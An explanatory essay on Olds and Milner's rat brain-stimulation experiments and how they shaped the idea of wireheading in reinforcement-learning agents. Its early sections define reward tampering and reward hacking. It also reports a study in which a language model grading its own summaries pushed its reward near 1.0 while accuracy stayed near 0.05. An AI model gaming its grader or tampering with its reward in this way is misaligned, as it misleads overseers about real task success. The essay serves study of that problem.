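# How brain-stimulation reward research shaped expectations about reinforcement-learning agents

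## What are brain-stimulation reward and a reinforcement-learning agent?

Brain-stimulation reward is an effect in which an animal repeats any action that turns on an electric current in certain parts of its brain. James Olds and Peter Milner reported it in rats in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). In the famous version, a rat with fine wire electrodes in its brain stands in a small box with a lever. Pressing the lever sends a brief current through the electrodes. The rat keeps pressing, at some electrode sites several thousand times an hour, even though the current comes with no food, water or mate. The procedure is called self-stimulation because the animal delivers the current to itself.

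A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that adjusts its behavior according to a number it receives, called the reward. Programmers choose the number to stand for success at some task, such as winning a game or giving an answer that human raters prefer. The lever-pressing rat became the standard picture of how this could go wrong. A program with access to the source of its own reward might turn the number up and abandon the task. This failure is called wireheading, after the wire in the rat's head. More than seventy years after the experiment, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) still introduced the term with Olds and Milner's rats.

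### Reinforcement and the lever box

Reinforcement is an increase in how often an action occurs because of what followed it. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting sits more often. Whether the dog enjoys the biscuit is not part of this definition, but early versions of the idea did refer to such feelings. Edward Thorndike, the American psychologist who stated it as a law in 1911, wrote of responses followed by "satisfaction". When Olds and Milner made their discovery, reinforcement was central to how psychologists thought about learning, as Norgren (2015) recalls in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*.

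Researchers studied it with the Skinner box, a small enclosure named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. The box contains a single device, usually a lever or pedal, and pressing it brings the reward. The experimenter counts the presses, and a higher rate means a stronger reward.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) compares how often rats pressed a pedal for electrical brain stimulation with a baseline measured without current. The pedal sat where a rat would step on it while looking out of the box's only opening, so even with no current the rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour. After that they pressed about five times an hour or less. With current at a rewarding site, they pressed 200 times or more in the first hour. With current at a punishing site, they pressed two or three times in the entire experiment. Each shock lasted at most half a second, even if the rat held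 the pedal down, so it had to let go and press again to get another.

Extinction is the decline of a reinforced action once the reward stops coming. For example, someone using a broken vending machine might put in a few more coins before giving up. Psychologists use extinction as a second measurement, because the number of times an animal presses a lever after it stops delivering rewards gives some idea of how strong the habit was.

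Around 1950, the main explanation for why food reinforces behaviour was drive reduction, the theory that reward is only the easing of a need. As Olds described it, lack of food or damage to tissue sets off a massive discharge from the body's receptors into the nervous system. This discharge is the drive, and it stirs up all kinds of behaviour, useful or useless. Cues in the surroundings then select whichever response relieved the same drive before, and each new relief strengthens the connection between cue and response. In this theory, pain drives behaviour and relief from pain guides it, with no role for pleasure. In a later essay, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds stated the resulting law: "Learning occurs only when discomfort is relieved."

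Animals that seek out novelty, sex or food that merely tastes good were an obvious problem for the theory. Its defenders redescribed each of these as a need that hurt when it went unmet. Olds remembered them also answering every objection by asking why evolution would have kept behaviour that did not repair damage or discomfort.

Brain stimulation allowed a physical test of the disputed theory that reward is always a fall in excitation. If the theory were right, adding excitation to the brain should never act as a reward. Olds concluded from his experiments with rats that this implication was false, and he seems right on that point. But he allowed that at sites where the current also made rats eat, it might be quieting some conflicting drive, which would fit the theory.

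Under drive reduction, a reward stops being rewarding once it has satisfied the need behind it, as when a fed rat has no hunger left to reduce. A reward that satisfies no need has no such built-in stopping point, and this later mattered for machines.

### The machine's loop

A reinforcement-learning program runs in a loop. At each step, the agent gets a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then gets a reward and a new state.

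The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how steeply future rewards are discounted. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Value and reward can differ greatly. A can-collecting robot gets no reward while its battery charges, but a full battery has high value because it lets the robot collect cans later.

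Learning means changing the policy so that the return goes up. One simple method keeps a preference score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. Take an agent with two actions, press and wait, that happens to press and receives a reward of 1:

- Before: both scores are 0, so the probability of pressing is 0.5.
- Update: the score for pressing rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the score for waiting falls by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
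- After: the probability of pressing is e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73.

A second rewarded press raises the probability of pressing to about 0.82. Pressing became more likely because a positive number followed it, which is reinforcement in the psychologist's sense. The program only does arithmetic, and it doesn't need to predict reward, have a concept of it or feel anything about it.

In this basic form, the method does not produce extinction. An unrewarded press multiplies the update by zero, so the habit would never fade. Practical versions subtract a baseline, often the average reward so far, from each reward. When a press stops being rewarded, the difference becomes negative and the probability of pressing drops.

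A model-based agent predicts what each course of action would lead to and picks the one with the highest predicted return. Unlike a simpler agent, it represents its reward, and in principle it could work out that some action would change the reward directly, without ever having tried it. A simpler agent would first have to take that action by chance.

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, later linked the research on rats to reinforcement-learning programs. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes the signal that dopamine neurons carry as a reward prediction error, and many of these programs learn from this kind of signal.

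### Wireheading, reward tampering and reward hacking

Diagrams of the reinforcement-learning loop show reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent. In a working system, that arrow stands for sensors, a grader, the code that turns their output into a number, and the place where the computer stores that number. Together these make up the reward channel. The usual formalism places the reward channel outside the agent, which cannot change it at will, because the reward defines the task. On an actual computer, this assumes that the agent cannot write to the files that determine or store its reward.

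*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the assumption fails. It distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Its running example is an agent that pushes objects around a grid and is rewarded with the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. The two rewards agree as long as the formula doesn't change. If the agent can rewrite the formula so that rocks add to the reward, it can get a high observed reward by pushing rocks into the goal area, which lowers the intended reward.

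Wireheading is obtaining reward by acting on the reward channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. In AI systems, the technical name for this is reward tampering, which covers changes to the reward function, its inputs or its output. Reward hacking is a broader term for scoring high in any way the designers did not intend, whether or not the agent acts on the reward channel.

Suppose parents pay a teenager to keep a tidy room. The teenager photographs the room each evening, and an app judges the photograph and adds up the money. Shoving everything under the bed is reward hacking without tampering, because the photograph is accurate and the app works as built, but "no clothes in view" was a poor stand-in for "tidy". Sending last week's photograph tampers with an input, editing the app so that every photograph passes tampers with the reward function, and typing a bigger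 total into the ledger tampers with the output. All four are reward hacking in the wide sense, but only the three that involve tampering count as wireheading.

In practice, writers use "wireheading" more loosely than this. Everitt and colleagues mostly keep the word for interference with the reward code or its output, and treat a corrupted input as a separate problem. In *Defining AI wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong says that an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal the channel is meant to measure. Suppose the goal is higher air pressure, so that people get better weather, and the agent pumps out carbon dioxide. The agent has failed badly, but Armstrong does not count this as wireheading because it has acted on far more than the measurement.

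AISafety.info's introductory article *What is wireheading* illustrates the idea with a counter in the agent's head that shows how satisfied the agent is. Something reaches in and turns the counter up, but the article doesn't specify who or what does this. In the rat studies, the experimenters implanted the wire and connected it to a lever, and the rat only had to press the lever. The worry about AI usually involves an agent that finds or creates its own way to turn up the counter, which requires much more of the agent.

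The distinction between tampering and other reward hacking determines which cases count as evidence that experiments on rats predicted how machines would behave. An electrode bypasses the rat's eyes, tongue and stomach and acts further along the reward channel. A program that exploits a loophole in a game's rules still receives its reward through the whole channel. The many cases of this second kind show that designers write bad scoring rules, which can be learned without experiments on rats. They are not evidence for the prediction, although people sometimes cite them as proof of it.

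### Three meanings of "reward"

The word "reward" can mean what feels good, what an animal or agent pursues, or what changes behaviour. The ambiguity is easy to miss because the same thing usually fits all three meanings, but it doesn't always. A smoker may crave a cigarette and get very little pleasure from it. A man who has just moved house may find himself driving to his old address because years of arriving home there shaped the habit, even though there is nothing there that he now wants or enjoys.

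Counting lever presses establishes only the last meaning. Olds used that meaning in his 1958 definition, which says that animals repeat rewarded responses more often than chance would predict. Schultz lists learning, approach, choice and emotion among the effects of rewards, and adds that emotion is hard to investigate in animals. But Olds went beyond his definition. In a later essay with "pleasure" in its title, he recalls that his first rat had "an excited and happy look". A press rate of 200 an hour cannot show whether the rat was happy, because a rat that enjoyed the current and a rat that felt driven to it without enjoyment might press equally fast.

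With machines, the question of feeling mostly doesn't arise, and the difficulty is keeping the other two meanings separate. Reward changes a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour by construction, as in the three lines of arithmetic above. It is a further claim that the trained agent pursues reward, and so would look for the reward channel if it could. The two claims are easy to confuse because researchers state the program's problem as maximising reward, which sounds like a description of what the program wants. Some definitions include the further claim. Everitt and colleagues call any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal a reinforcement-learning agent, which is sensible for studying what such an optimiser would have reason to do. Their definition leaves open whether training on reward produces such an optimiser.

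In an experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a small language model wrote summaries and graded them itself. When its own grade served as its reward, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy was about 0.05. When the grade came from outside, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Using the model's grades as its reward therefore changed how it graded. The model may have been seeking high grades. Alternatively, generous grades may have become more common because high rewards followed them, just as pressing became more common in the two-action example. Both explanations predict the same numbers here, and their predictions would differ only if the model encountered a way of getting reward that its training had never included.

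People have used the rat example to illustrate all of these meanings of "reward" at once, often in a single sentence. What did the animals do, and which sense of "reward" does their behaviour support? What did people infer about machines, and how much of that rested on the rat experiments? Now that capable machines exist, have they behaved as people expected?

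## What did Olds and Milner's rats do?

The discovery depended on a badly aimed electrode. In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist with a recent Harvard doctorate and almost no experience of brain surgery, joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal. Peter Milner, an engineer turned graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. Their target was the reticular formation, a region of the brainstem involved in arousal. Milner and another student, Seth Sharpless, had theorized that activity there made rewards reinforcing, but Shizgal recounts in *Brain Stimulation Reward* that the rats in their earlier tests tended to avoid the places in a maze where they had received the current.

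According to Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, Olds went in on a Sunday morning to check that everything was ready for a test the next day. He put his first rat in an open enclosure and gave it quarter-second bursts of current with a hand-held button. The rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. An X-ray showed that the electrode was much too far forward. McGill University's *Remembering Peter M. Milner (1919–2018)* places the tip in the lateral septal area, towards the front of the brain. Nobody could confirm this under a microscope, because the rat died before the tests were over and, as Norgren reports, its brain could not be recovered.

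Olds's memories of what he had expected don't quite agree. In his mid-1960s review, *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, he wrote that he had been "more or less expecting" the rat to dislike the current. In a later essay, he recalled misreading the title of a talk by psychologist Neal Miller and briefly thinking that Miller meant to reward animals by stimulating their brains.

Olds published the fullest early account in 1956, and Thompson reprints it. Whenever a rat went to corner A of a large box, the experimenter gave it a mild shock to the brain. It returned several times, then wandered off and fell asleep somewhere else. The next day it seemed even more interested in the corner. Olds and Milner first thought the rat was curious, but changed their minds when they found they could steer it. They gave it a small shock for each step towards corner B, and it got there within five minutes.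 After that they could direct it almost anywhere in the box. On a T-shaped platform it learned to turn right for the current. When they moved the current to the left arm, it eventually switched, with some guidance. Then they kept food from it for 24 hours and put mash at the end of both arms. The rat stopped halfway down the right arm, where the current came on, and never reached the food.

All of this came from one rat, and Barbara (2019) writes in *Olds et Milner* that Milner at first suspected that the rat was abnormal. The result was also hard to repeat. Olds recalled in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that some rats with electrodes aimed at or near the original point seemed to favour the current, while others reacted as if it were unpleasant. Olds and Milner needed a measurement to find out which sites worked.

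### The 1954 experiment

Olds and Milner chose a Skinner box, which Milner built because the laboratory didn't own one. They made the box very small and the lever very large so that a rat would soon press the lever by accident.

SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, give the design and results. The experiment used 15 male rats, each with electrodes at one site. After three days' recovery from surgery, each rat had daily sessions of three hours with the current on, followed by 30 minutes with it off. The experimenters set the voltage for each rat between 0.5 and 5 volts, just high enough to produce a noticeable effect. Afterwards they killed the rats and located the electrode tips under a microscope.

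NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that Olds and Milner divided the session into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. The percentages below are the share of intervals with a press.

| Electrode site | Rats | Current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
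| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |

The main result comes from only four rats, which had electrodes in the septal area. It is still convincing, because their lowest score with the current on was more than three times their highest score with it off. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, avoided the lever while it was live, so the current there was evidently a punishment. The two rats with electrodes in the tegmentum differed so much that the current's effect can't be inferred from their ranges.

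The scoring method did not measure how fast a rat pressed. A rat that pressed once every 30 seconds, or 120 times an hour, would have scored 100%, the same as one that pressed 5,000 times an hour. Even so, Olds and Milner called the reward's control over the septal rats "extreme", and possibly greater than that of any reward used before in animal experiments.

### Seventy-six electrodes

The very high press rates came from later work, which Olds reviewed in *Science* in 1958. In one early study he placed 76 electrodes, trying to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random. Rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of the sites and avoided the lever at 11, while the current had no motivational effect at the other 29. The rewarding sites were therefore not confined to one tiny spot that Olds had hit by luck. He later gave a lower estimate, that between a quarter and a third of the sites tested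 were rewarding, and about one in twelve was clearly aversive.

A rat stimulated at one of the best brain sites responded to the first shock by sniffing in all the corners and quickly handling whatever was in its path until it stepped on the pedal again. After two or three presses, it stopped wandering and settled into pressing once or twice a second.

How often the rats pressed the lever depended heavily on where the electrode was. Rates reached 7,000 presses an hour near the interpeduncular nucleus, in the midbrain. They were often around 5,000 in the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain involved in hunger, thirst and sex, but only 400 to 1,100 towards the front of it. Further forward, they rose again to about 3,000 in the preoptic area, then fell to about 200 in the front of the forebrain. By the mid-1960s Olds was reporting 10,000 presses an hour for the lateral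 hypothalamus.

Olds thought the top pressing rate at a site probably depended on how many rings of reward cells surrounded the electrode tip, so these numbers may not measure how good each site felt. He raised the current in steps of 10 microamperes (millionths of an ampere), assuming that a stronger current excites cells further from the tip. At some sites the rate kept climbing as the current rose. In the dorsal septal area it jumped to about 500 presses an hour and then stayed flat, in one rat up to 15 times the current needed to start it pressing. In the middle of the hypothalamus, the rate rose, dipped and rose again, which Olds attributed to the spreading current reaching cells with a punishing effect.

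This may help to explain a result that fits poorly with the idea that rats seek as much stimulation as possible. Stein and Ray gave rats two levers that delivered the same burst of current. Pressing one lever also raised the current slightly for the next burst, and pressing the other lowered it. Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* reproduces the records of two rats, one over six hours and the other over four. Both rats switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within fairly narrow bounds. Shizgal notes that other rats consistently chose stronger bursts over weaker ones. Rats seem to prefer more current, but only up to a point.

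### How hard and how long they worked

Olds measured the strength of the drive with an obstruction box, which had a lever at each end and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid to get three more stimulations at the other. The shock to its feet increased as the test went on. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain to reach brain stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours did to reach food. In 1958 Olds estimated that the drive was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. In his later essay he gave the ratio as four to one. The lower figure is safer to use. Other experiments tested whether rats would choose the current over food until they starved.

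How long rats kept pressing depended on where the electrode was. In sessions of an hour a day, rats kept up a steady rate for months at both hypothalamic and forebrain sites. The sites differed when Olds left the current available for two days. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area of the forebrain pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when the current was available all day. Olds concluded that forebrain sites showed some genuine satiation and hypothalamic sites did not.

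Retellings often merge the two. ENS Lyon's *Découverte du circuit de la récompense*, a French teaching document, describes a rat with electrodes in the septal area that stimulates itself without stopping, even to eat. Olds and Milner got their famous 1954 result in the septal area, but Olds later found that rats stimulated there became satiated. The caption of Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* combines 24 hours without rest with a rate of 5,000 presses an hour, more than double the rate in the 26-hour record.

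### When the current stopped

Both retellings also leave out what the rats did once pressing no longer worked. The first rat in the lever box took between two and five minutes to learn, and then pressed about once every five seconds. After half an hour, the experimenter turned off the current. In the 1956 account reprinted by Thompson, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. It had made some 300 rewarded presses by then, and seven more would take about 35 seconds at its earlier pace. If the experimenter turned the current back on and gave the rat one free shock, which psychologists call "priming", it started pressing again. Olds and Milner could repeat the cycle as often as they liked, and Shizgal describes such rapid extinction as typical of self-stimulation.

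The rat stopped after seven unrewarded presses, which is odd if reward works by stamping in a habit, because one of the most powerful rewards ever given to a rat should have left a strong one. Perhaps each burst of current produced an urge for the next, which faded within seconds unless another burst renewed it. Or the rat may have noticed that the current was off. Every earlier press had worked at once, so seven failures would have been enough to tell. If so, the free shock restarted the pressing because it signaled that the current was back.

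Olds's critics explained the lever pressing by something like the fading urge. Olds recalled in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that some suggested the first shock left an unpleasant aftereffect, like an itch, and the rat pressed again to relieve it. Others thought the current merely excited the rat, and that an excited rat in a tiny box with a huge lever could hardly avoid pressing it.

Olds answered both objections with a maze. He compared rats running for brain stimulation with rats running for food, all of them 24 hours hungry. The stimulation group learned almost as fast as the food group and by the end ran at least as fast. Random excitement would not have taught them the route. The first run of each day mattered more, because by then the rats had gone since the previous day's session without any current. Olds gives these average times for the stimulation group:

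- Day 1: over 100 seconds
- Day 2: about 50 seconds
- Day 3: 30 seconds
- Day 4: 12 seconds

The rats got no free shock to start them off, and an itch that lasts a few seconds could not have lasted overnight. Olds wrote in his later essay that the rats made no errors on these morning runs. Given the 50 seconds on the second day, this was probably true only once they had practised.

In *Successive sensory discriminative behavior maintained by intracranial self-stimulation reinforcement*, a noise and a light together signaled when pressing would work. The gap between one signal and the next varied from 7.5 seconds to 30 minutes, but its length didn't affect how soon or how fast the animals pressed. This also suggests that they didn't depend on an urge left over from the last burst, which should have made them slower to start after a long gap. Most of them also kept responding promptly to the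 signal well after the experimenters had stopped the reward, so extinction wasn't always as abrupt as in the first rat.

In the morning runs, the rats seem to remember the stimulation at the end of the maze and go to get it, but the runs don't quite prove this. The start box could have become a cue that set off a well-practised run regardless of what lay at the end, much as a man might drive to his old address out of habit. Running times alone can't distinguish these explanations. An experimenter would have to make the stimulation worthless while the rat was somewhere else, then put the rat back in the maze and see if it still ran. Shizgal reports that a self-stimulating rat whose path to the lever is blocked will look for another path, which a fixed sequence of movements would not allow. A rat that pursues the current as a goal also has good reason to give up when the lever stops delivering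 it. The quick extinction is therefore compatible with the morning runs, and neither fits the popular image of a rat that can't leave its lever.

### The damage to drive reduction

The itch objection was also a way to save drive-reduction theory. If every press relieved a discomfort caused by the previous shock, self-stimulation was another case of relief. The maze runs made this implausible, so the theory's defenders had to explain why rats would work to start a current when nothing was bothering them.

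Olds's map of the brain was further evidence against a theory that equated reward with falling excitation. He found more than three times as many sites where added excitation was rewarding as sites where it was punishing, and concluded that the brain could not be organised mainly to reduce its own excitation.

The results on eating were nearly the opposite of what the theory implied. Stimulating the outer part of the rear hypothalamus made rats eat more, as if it made them hungrier, and electrodes there usually produced extremely high rates of self-stimulation. Electrodes nearer the midline, where the current seemed to reduce hunger, usually produced much lower rates. At one forebrain site the current increased eating by almost 50%, and the rat still pressed for it more than 1,000 times an hour.

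Bodily needs affected how much a rat would press, even though the current satisfied none of them. At some sites, rats pressed more when they were hungry. One castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, deep in the forebrain, pressed for 15 microamperes when it had plenty of testosterone but ignored 55 when it had little. Across 16 animals, hunger tended to raise the pressing rate at sites where testosterone lowered it, and to lower the rate where testosterone raised it. Olds took this as a sign that the reward system had separate parts for food and sex.

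These findings refute the claim that all reward is relief, though some reward may be. In *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, Olds accepted that rewarding stimulation near the olfactory cortex seemed to ease pain or anxiety, but added that in parts of the hypothalamus it did not. At some sites, the psychologist Warren Roberts found animals that worked to turn the current on and then worked quickly to turn it off. Other animals pressed very fast while shut in with the lever, but fled the box if they could find a way out.

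### From "reinforcement" to "pleasure centers"

In 1954 Olds and Milner put "positive reinforcement" in their title and defined their terms by what the animals did. They called stimulation rewarding "in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself" frequently and for long periods. But Barbara found that the *Montreal Gazette* was already using bolder language that year, when it announced the discovery of the brain's pleasure area.

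Olds adopted the word himself in October 1956, when *Scientific American* published his article *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. He reused the title for the later essay. The change probably seemed smaller to him than it does now. Norgren, his student in the 1960s, recalls that at the time "reinforcement was synonymous with reward, and reward meant pleasure". Norgren thinks Olds and Milner moved to the Skinner box partly to make the finding respectable to learning researchers.

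The dispute over drive reduction encouraged the same step. Supporters of drive reduction had rejected the older hedonistic view that pleasure pulls behaviour forward as well as pain pushing it. When their theory failed, hedonism seemed right, and in 1958 Olds wrote that his results pointed to a physical basis for it. But his experiments had shown only that the rats sought the stimulation, not that they felt pleasure. In *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation excerpted in 2022, B. F. Skinner did not mention pleasure when he welcomed the discovery as an important step towards the physiology of reinforcement and noted "some puzzling differences" from behaviour reinforced with food.

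## Did rats really starve for the stimulation?

The best-known version of the story, in which the rats kept pressing the lever until they died, comes from a later experiment, not from Olds and Milner's. Routtenberg and Lindy reported it in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965). Six of their 14 rats starved themselves, but the feeding schedule was a major factor.

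### One hour a day

Routtenberg and Lindy gave each rat one hour a day when it could press for food or stimulate its own brain. It had no access to either for the other 23 hours.

All four rats with electrodes in the septal area kept their weight. Of the ten with electrodes in the hypothalamus, four kept their weight, while six largely ignored the food and spent most of the hour stimulating themselves. Routtenberg and Lindy called the four hypothalamic rats that kept their weight the survivors, so some or all of the six presumably died.

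The rats could eat or press for stimulation only during the same hour each day, so a rat that pressed through the hour couldn't make up the meal later. It could starve just by preferring the current for that hour. We can't tell from this experiment whether the rats would have given up food altogether if both had been available all day.

Restricted feeding can also kill rats with no wire in their brains. In his 1967 book *Theory of Motivation*, the psychologist Robert Bolles reviewed experiments that measured how much hungry rats ran in an activity wheel. A surprisingly large proportion of the rats died, and the experimenters often mentioned this only in a footnote. Starvation on a restricted feeding schedule is therefore weak evidence that brain stimulation is the greatest pleasure a rat can have, since few people would conclude the same about running.

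Some rats did die when they had unlimited access to drugs. In 1985 Bozarth and Wise let rats inject themselves with cocaine or heroin at any hour for 30 days; 90% of the cocaine group and 36% of the heroin group died. Popular accounts sometimes put the drug and brain-stimulation results in a single sentence, which may have helped spread the story that rats pressed the lever for stimulation until they died.

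### Why only some of the rats starved

The starving rats' electrodes lay mostly within the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the lateral hypothalamus and links the midbrain to the forebrain. The four hypothalamic rats that kept their weight had electrodes further to the side.

Spies found a similar division in 1965, when he gave hungry rats a choice between food and stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus kept choosing stimulation, while the others had switched to food by 48 hours. Both results fit Olds's finding that rats became satiated with stimulation at forebrain sites but not at hypothalamic ones.

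Hunger may not have driven rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus back to their food, because at some sites it makes rats press more for stimulation. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports this effect in the part of the lateral hypothalamus where stimulation also makes rats eat. A rat that had missed one meal may therefore have pressed even more when the next was available.

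### Current without the forced choice

In 1964 Valenstein and Beer gave one rat continuous access to stimulation for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day. It must have left the lever to drink, because a rat dies within days without water. It very probably ate and slept too, because few rats would last 20 days without food or without sleep. If it pressed once or twice a second, as Olds's rats did at the best sites, it would have spent between a quarter and half of its time pressing. This is only one animal, but it shows that a rat can keep up this rate for almost three weeks and survive.

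A later study, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, stimulated the medial forebrain bundle on both sides of rats' brains continuously for up to six weeks. The rats' weight fell when the current came on, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then rose while the current was still running. The researchers concluded that this "unambiguously" refuted the old idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat.

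That goes too far, because the experimenters delivered the current whether or not the rats ate, so the rats never had to give up a meal for it. The result does rule out a different explanation of the starvation, that the current destroys a rat's appetite. The six rats in 1965 more likely starved because they had to fit pressing and eating into the same hour.

### Do animals prefer the current to food?

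Even when animals choose directly between stimulation and food, they don't always choose stimulation. In 1958 Bursten and Delgado found that their monkeys preferred food. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of research on stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, describes a macaque that gripped its stimulation trigger so tightly that the experimenter couldn't pry it loose. A mechanic at the air-force base where this happened eventually rigged up a motor from an aircraft's landing gear to pull it away. The review's source is a personal communication about an unpublished experiment, so the story deserves less weight than Bursten and Delgado's result. The two are compatible, since a monkey might grip the trigger that tightly and still prefer food.

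In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making than Food*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) offered rats a choice between sugar pellets and brain stimulation at various frequencies. The rats either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference. But when they chose between a larger and a smaller amount of the same reward, they engaged more with the task and chose the larger amount more consistently for stimulation than for sugar. One likely reason is that stimulation doesn't fill rats up as sugar pellets do. Someone who saw only how eagerly the rats worked for stimulation might have wrongly guessed that they would choose it over sugar.

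### Pressing through a shock

An electrode excites every kind of nerve fibre near its tip, which makes it hard to know what the animal is working for. Newer experiments use light instead. Researchers make a mouse's dopamine neurons sensitive to light, usually with a virus that carries the necessary gene. They then run an optical fibre into the brain, and the mouse presses a lever to switch on a laser. The light activates the dopamine neurons but not their neighbours.

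*Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues, 2015) used this method to test whether mice would accept pain for stimulation of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain. For 12 days the mice could earn up to 80 stimulations in a two-hour session, and they soon reached the limit in under an hour. Then, in four shorter sessions, every third stimulation came with a half-second shock to the feet. A mouse that took all 40 stimulations available in one of these sessions received 13 shocks.

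Of 34 mice, 23 kept stimulating themselves almost as much as before, ten cut back by more than 80%, and one fell in between. In the same test, only five of 22 mice pressing for cocaine persisted, and none of 13 pressing for sugar water did.

The experiment shows that mice may accept more pain for stimulation than for sugar, but it falls well short of showing that they value stimulation above survival. The experimenters had chosen a shock strong enough to stop all pressing for sugar, and the mice in the sugar group had as much ordinary food as they wanted. A hungry mouse might have accepted the shocks for a meal.

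Pascoli's group repeated the test with 109 mice in 2018, and Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) gives the split as 60% to 40%. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in China, in which mice poked their noses into a hole to turn on the laser. *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on another 124 mice in Geneva.

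| Experiment | Mice | Persisted through shock |
|---|---|---|
| Pascoli and colleagues, 2015 | 34 | 68% |
| 2018 follow-up, in Nature News | 109 | 60% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Groups of 20 to 24 | 30–50% |
| Pascoli and colleagues, 2026 | 124 | 42% |

Experiments in two countries, using slightly different procedures, have found both groups of mice, but in different proportions. The highest figure comes from the smallest of the Geneva experiments, and the 2026 test there used a slightly stronger shock than the 2015 one. The laboratories also sorted the mice differently. The safest estimate is that roughly half of mice persist, and the true share surely depends on how much the shock hurts.

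### What separates the mice that stop

In 2015 Pascoli and colleagues found no sign that the mice that persisted did so because they wanted the stimulation more or felt less pain. Both groups took about equally long to pull their tails out of hot water, and they gave up at about the same point when the number of presses needed for each stimulation kept rising. Yang and colleagues got the same two results, using a hot plate to test for pain, although their persistent mice had already been taking more stimulation before the shocks began.

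In the 2015 experiment, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions, fired more readily in the mice that persisted than in those that stopped. When the researchers used a drug to quieten this region in 16 mice, only five persisted through the shocks. In a later round without the drug, 14 of the same 16 persisted. The order of the rounds could have contributed to this difference, since the mice had already experienced the shocks by the second round. But on the drug, the mice also persisted much less often than the original 34.

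In the 2018 experiment, the researchers altered the connection between this region and the dorsal striatum, which helps to control voluntary action. Strengthening the connection made mice that had stopped begin to persist, and weakening it made persistent mice less willing to risk a shock. The changes in behaviour lasted six days.

Yang and colleagues also quietened the superior colliculus, a midbrain region involved in detecting threats. This raised the number of persistent mice from six of 20 to 16 of 20, without changing how much the mice worked for the laser when there was no shock. So the same reward can produce an animal that won't stop or one that gives up quickly, depending on how the rest of the brain responds to the shock. The popular story leaves this out because it explains the behaviour by the strength of the reward alone.

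### Fat or light

The 2026 experiment in Geneva also let mice choose between a drop of a fatty solution and a brief stimulation of two bursts of laser light. The mice were not short of food. Of 68 mice, 40% preferred the fat, 41% had no clear preference and 19% preferred the light.

The researchers then made the stimulation much stronger for 27 of the mice, with 30 bursts instead of two. About half switched to the light, joining the quarter that had preferred it all along, and the remaining 22% still chose the fat. An experimenter can therefore turn a minority preference into a majority one by strengthening the stimulation.

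Another 29 mice kept the weak stimulation and had more than 500 further trials with it over four weeks. They did not come to prefer it, which counts against the idea that stimulation gradually overrides an animal's other preferences. The mice that had started with no preference shifted slightly towards the fat.

In a separate test, all 27 mice preferred the strong stimulation until the researchers paired it with a risk of shock. Eighteen then switched to the fat, and nine kept choosing the stimulation.

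### How much is enough

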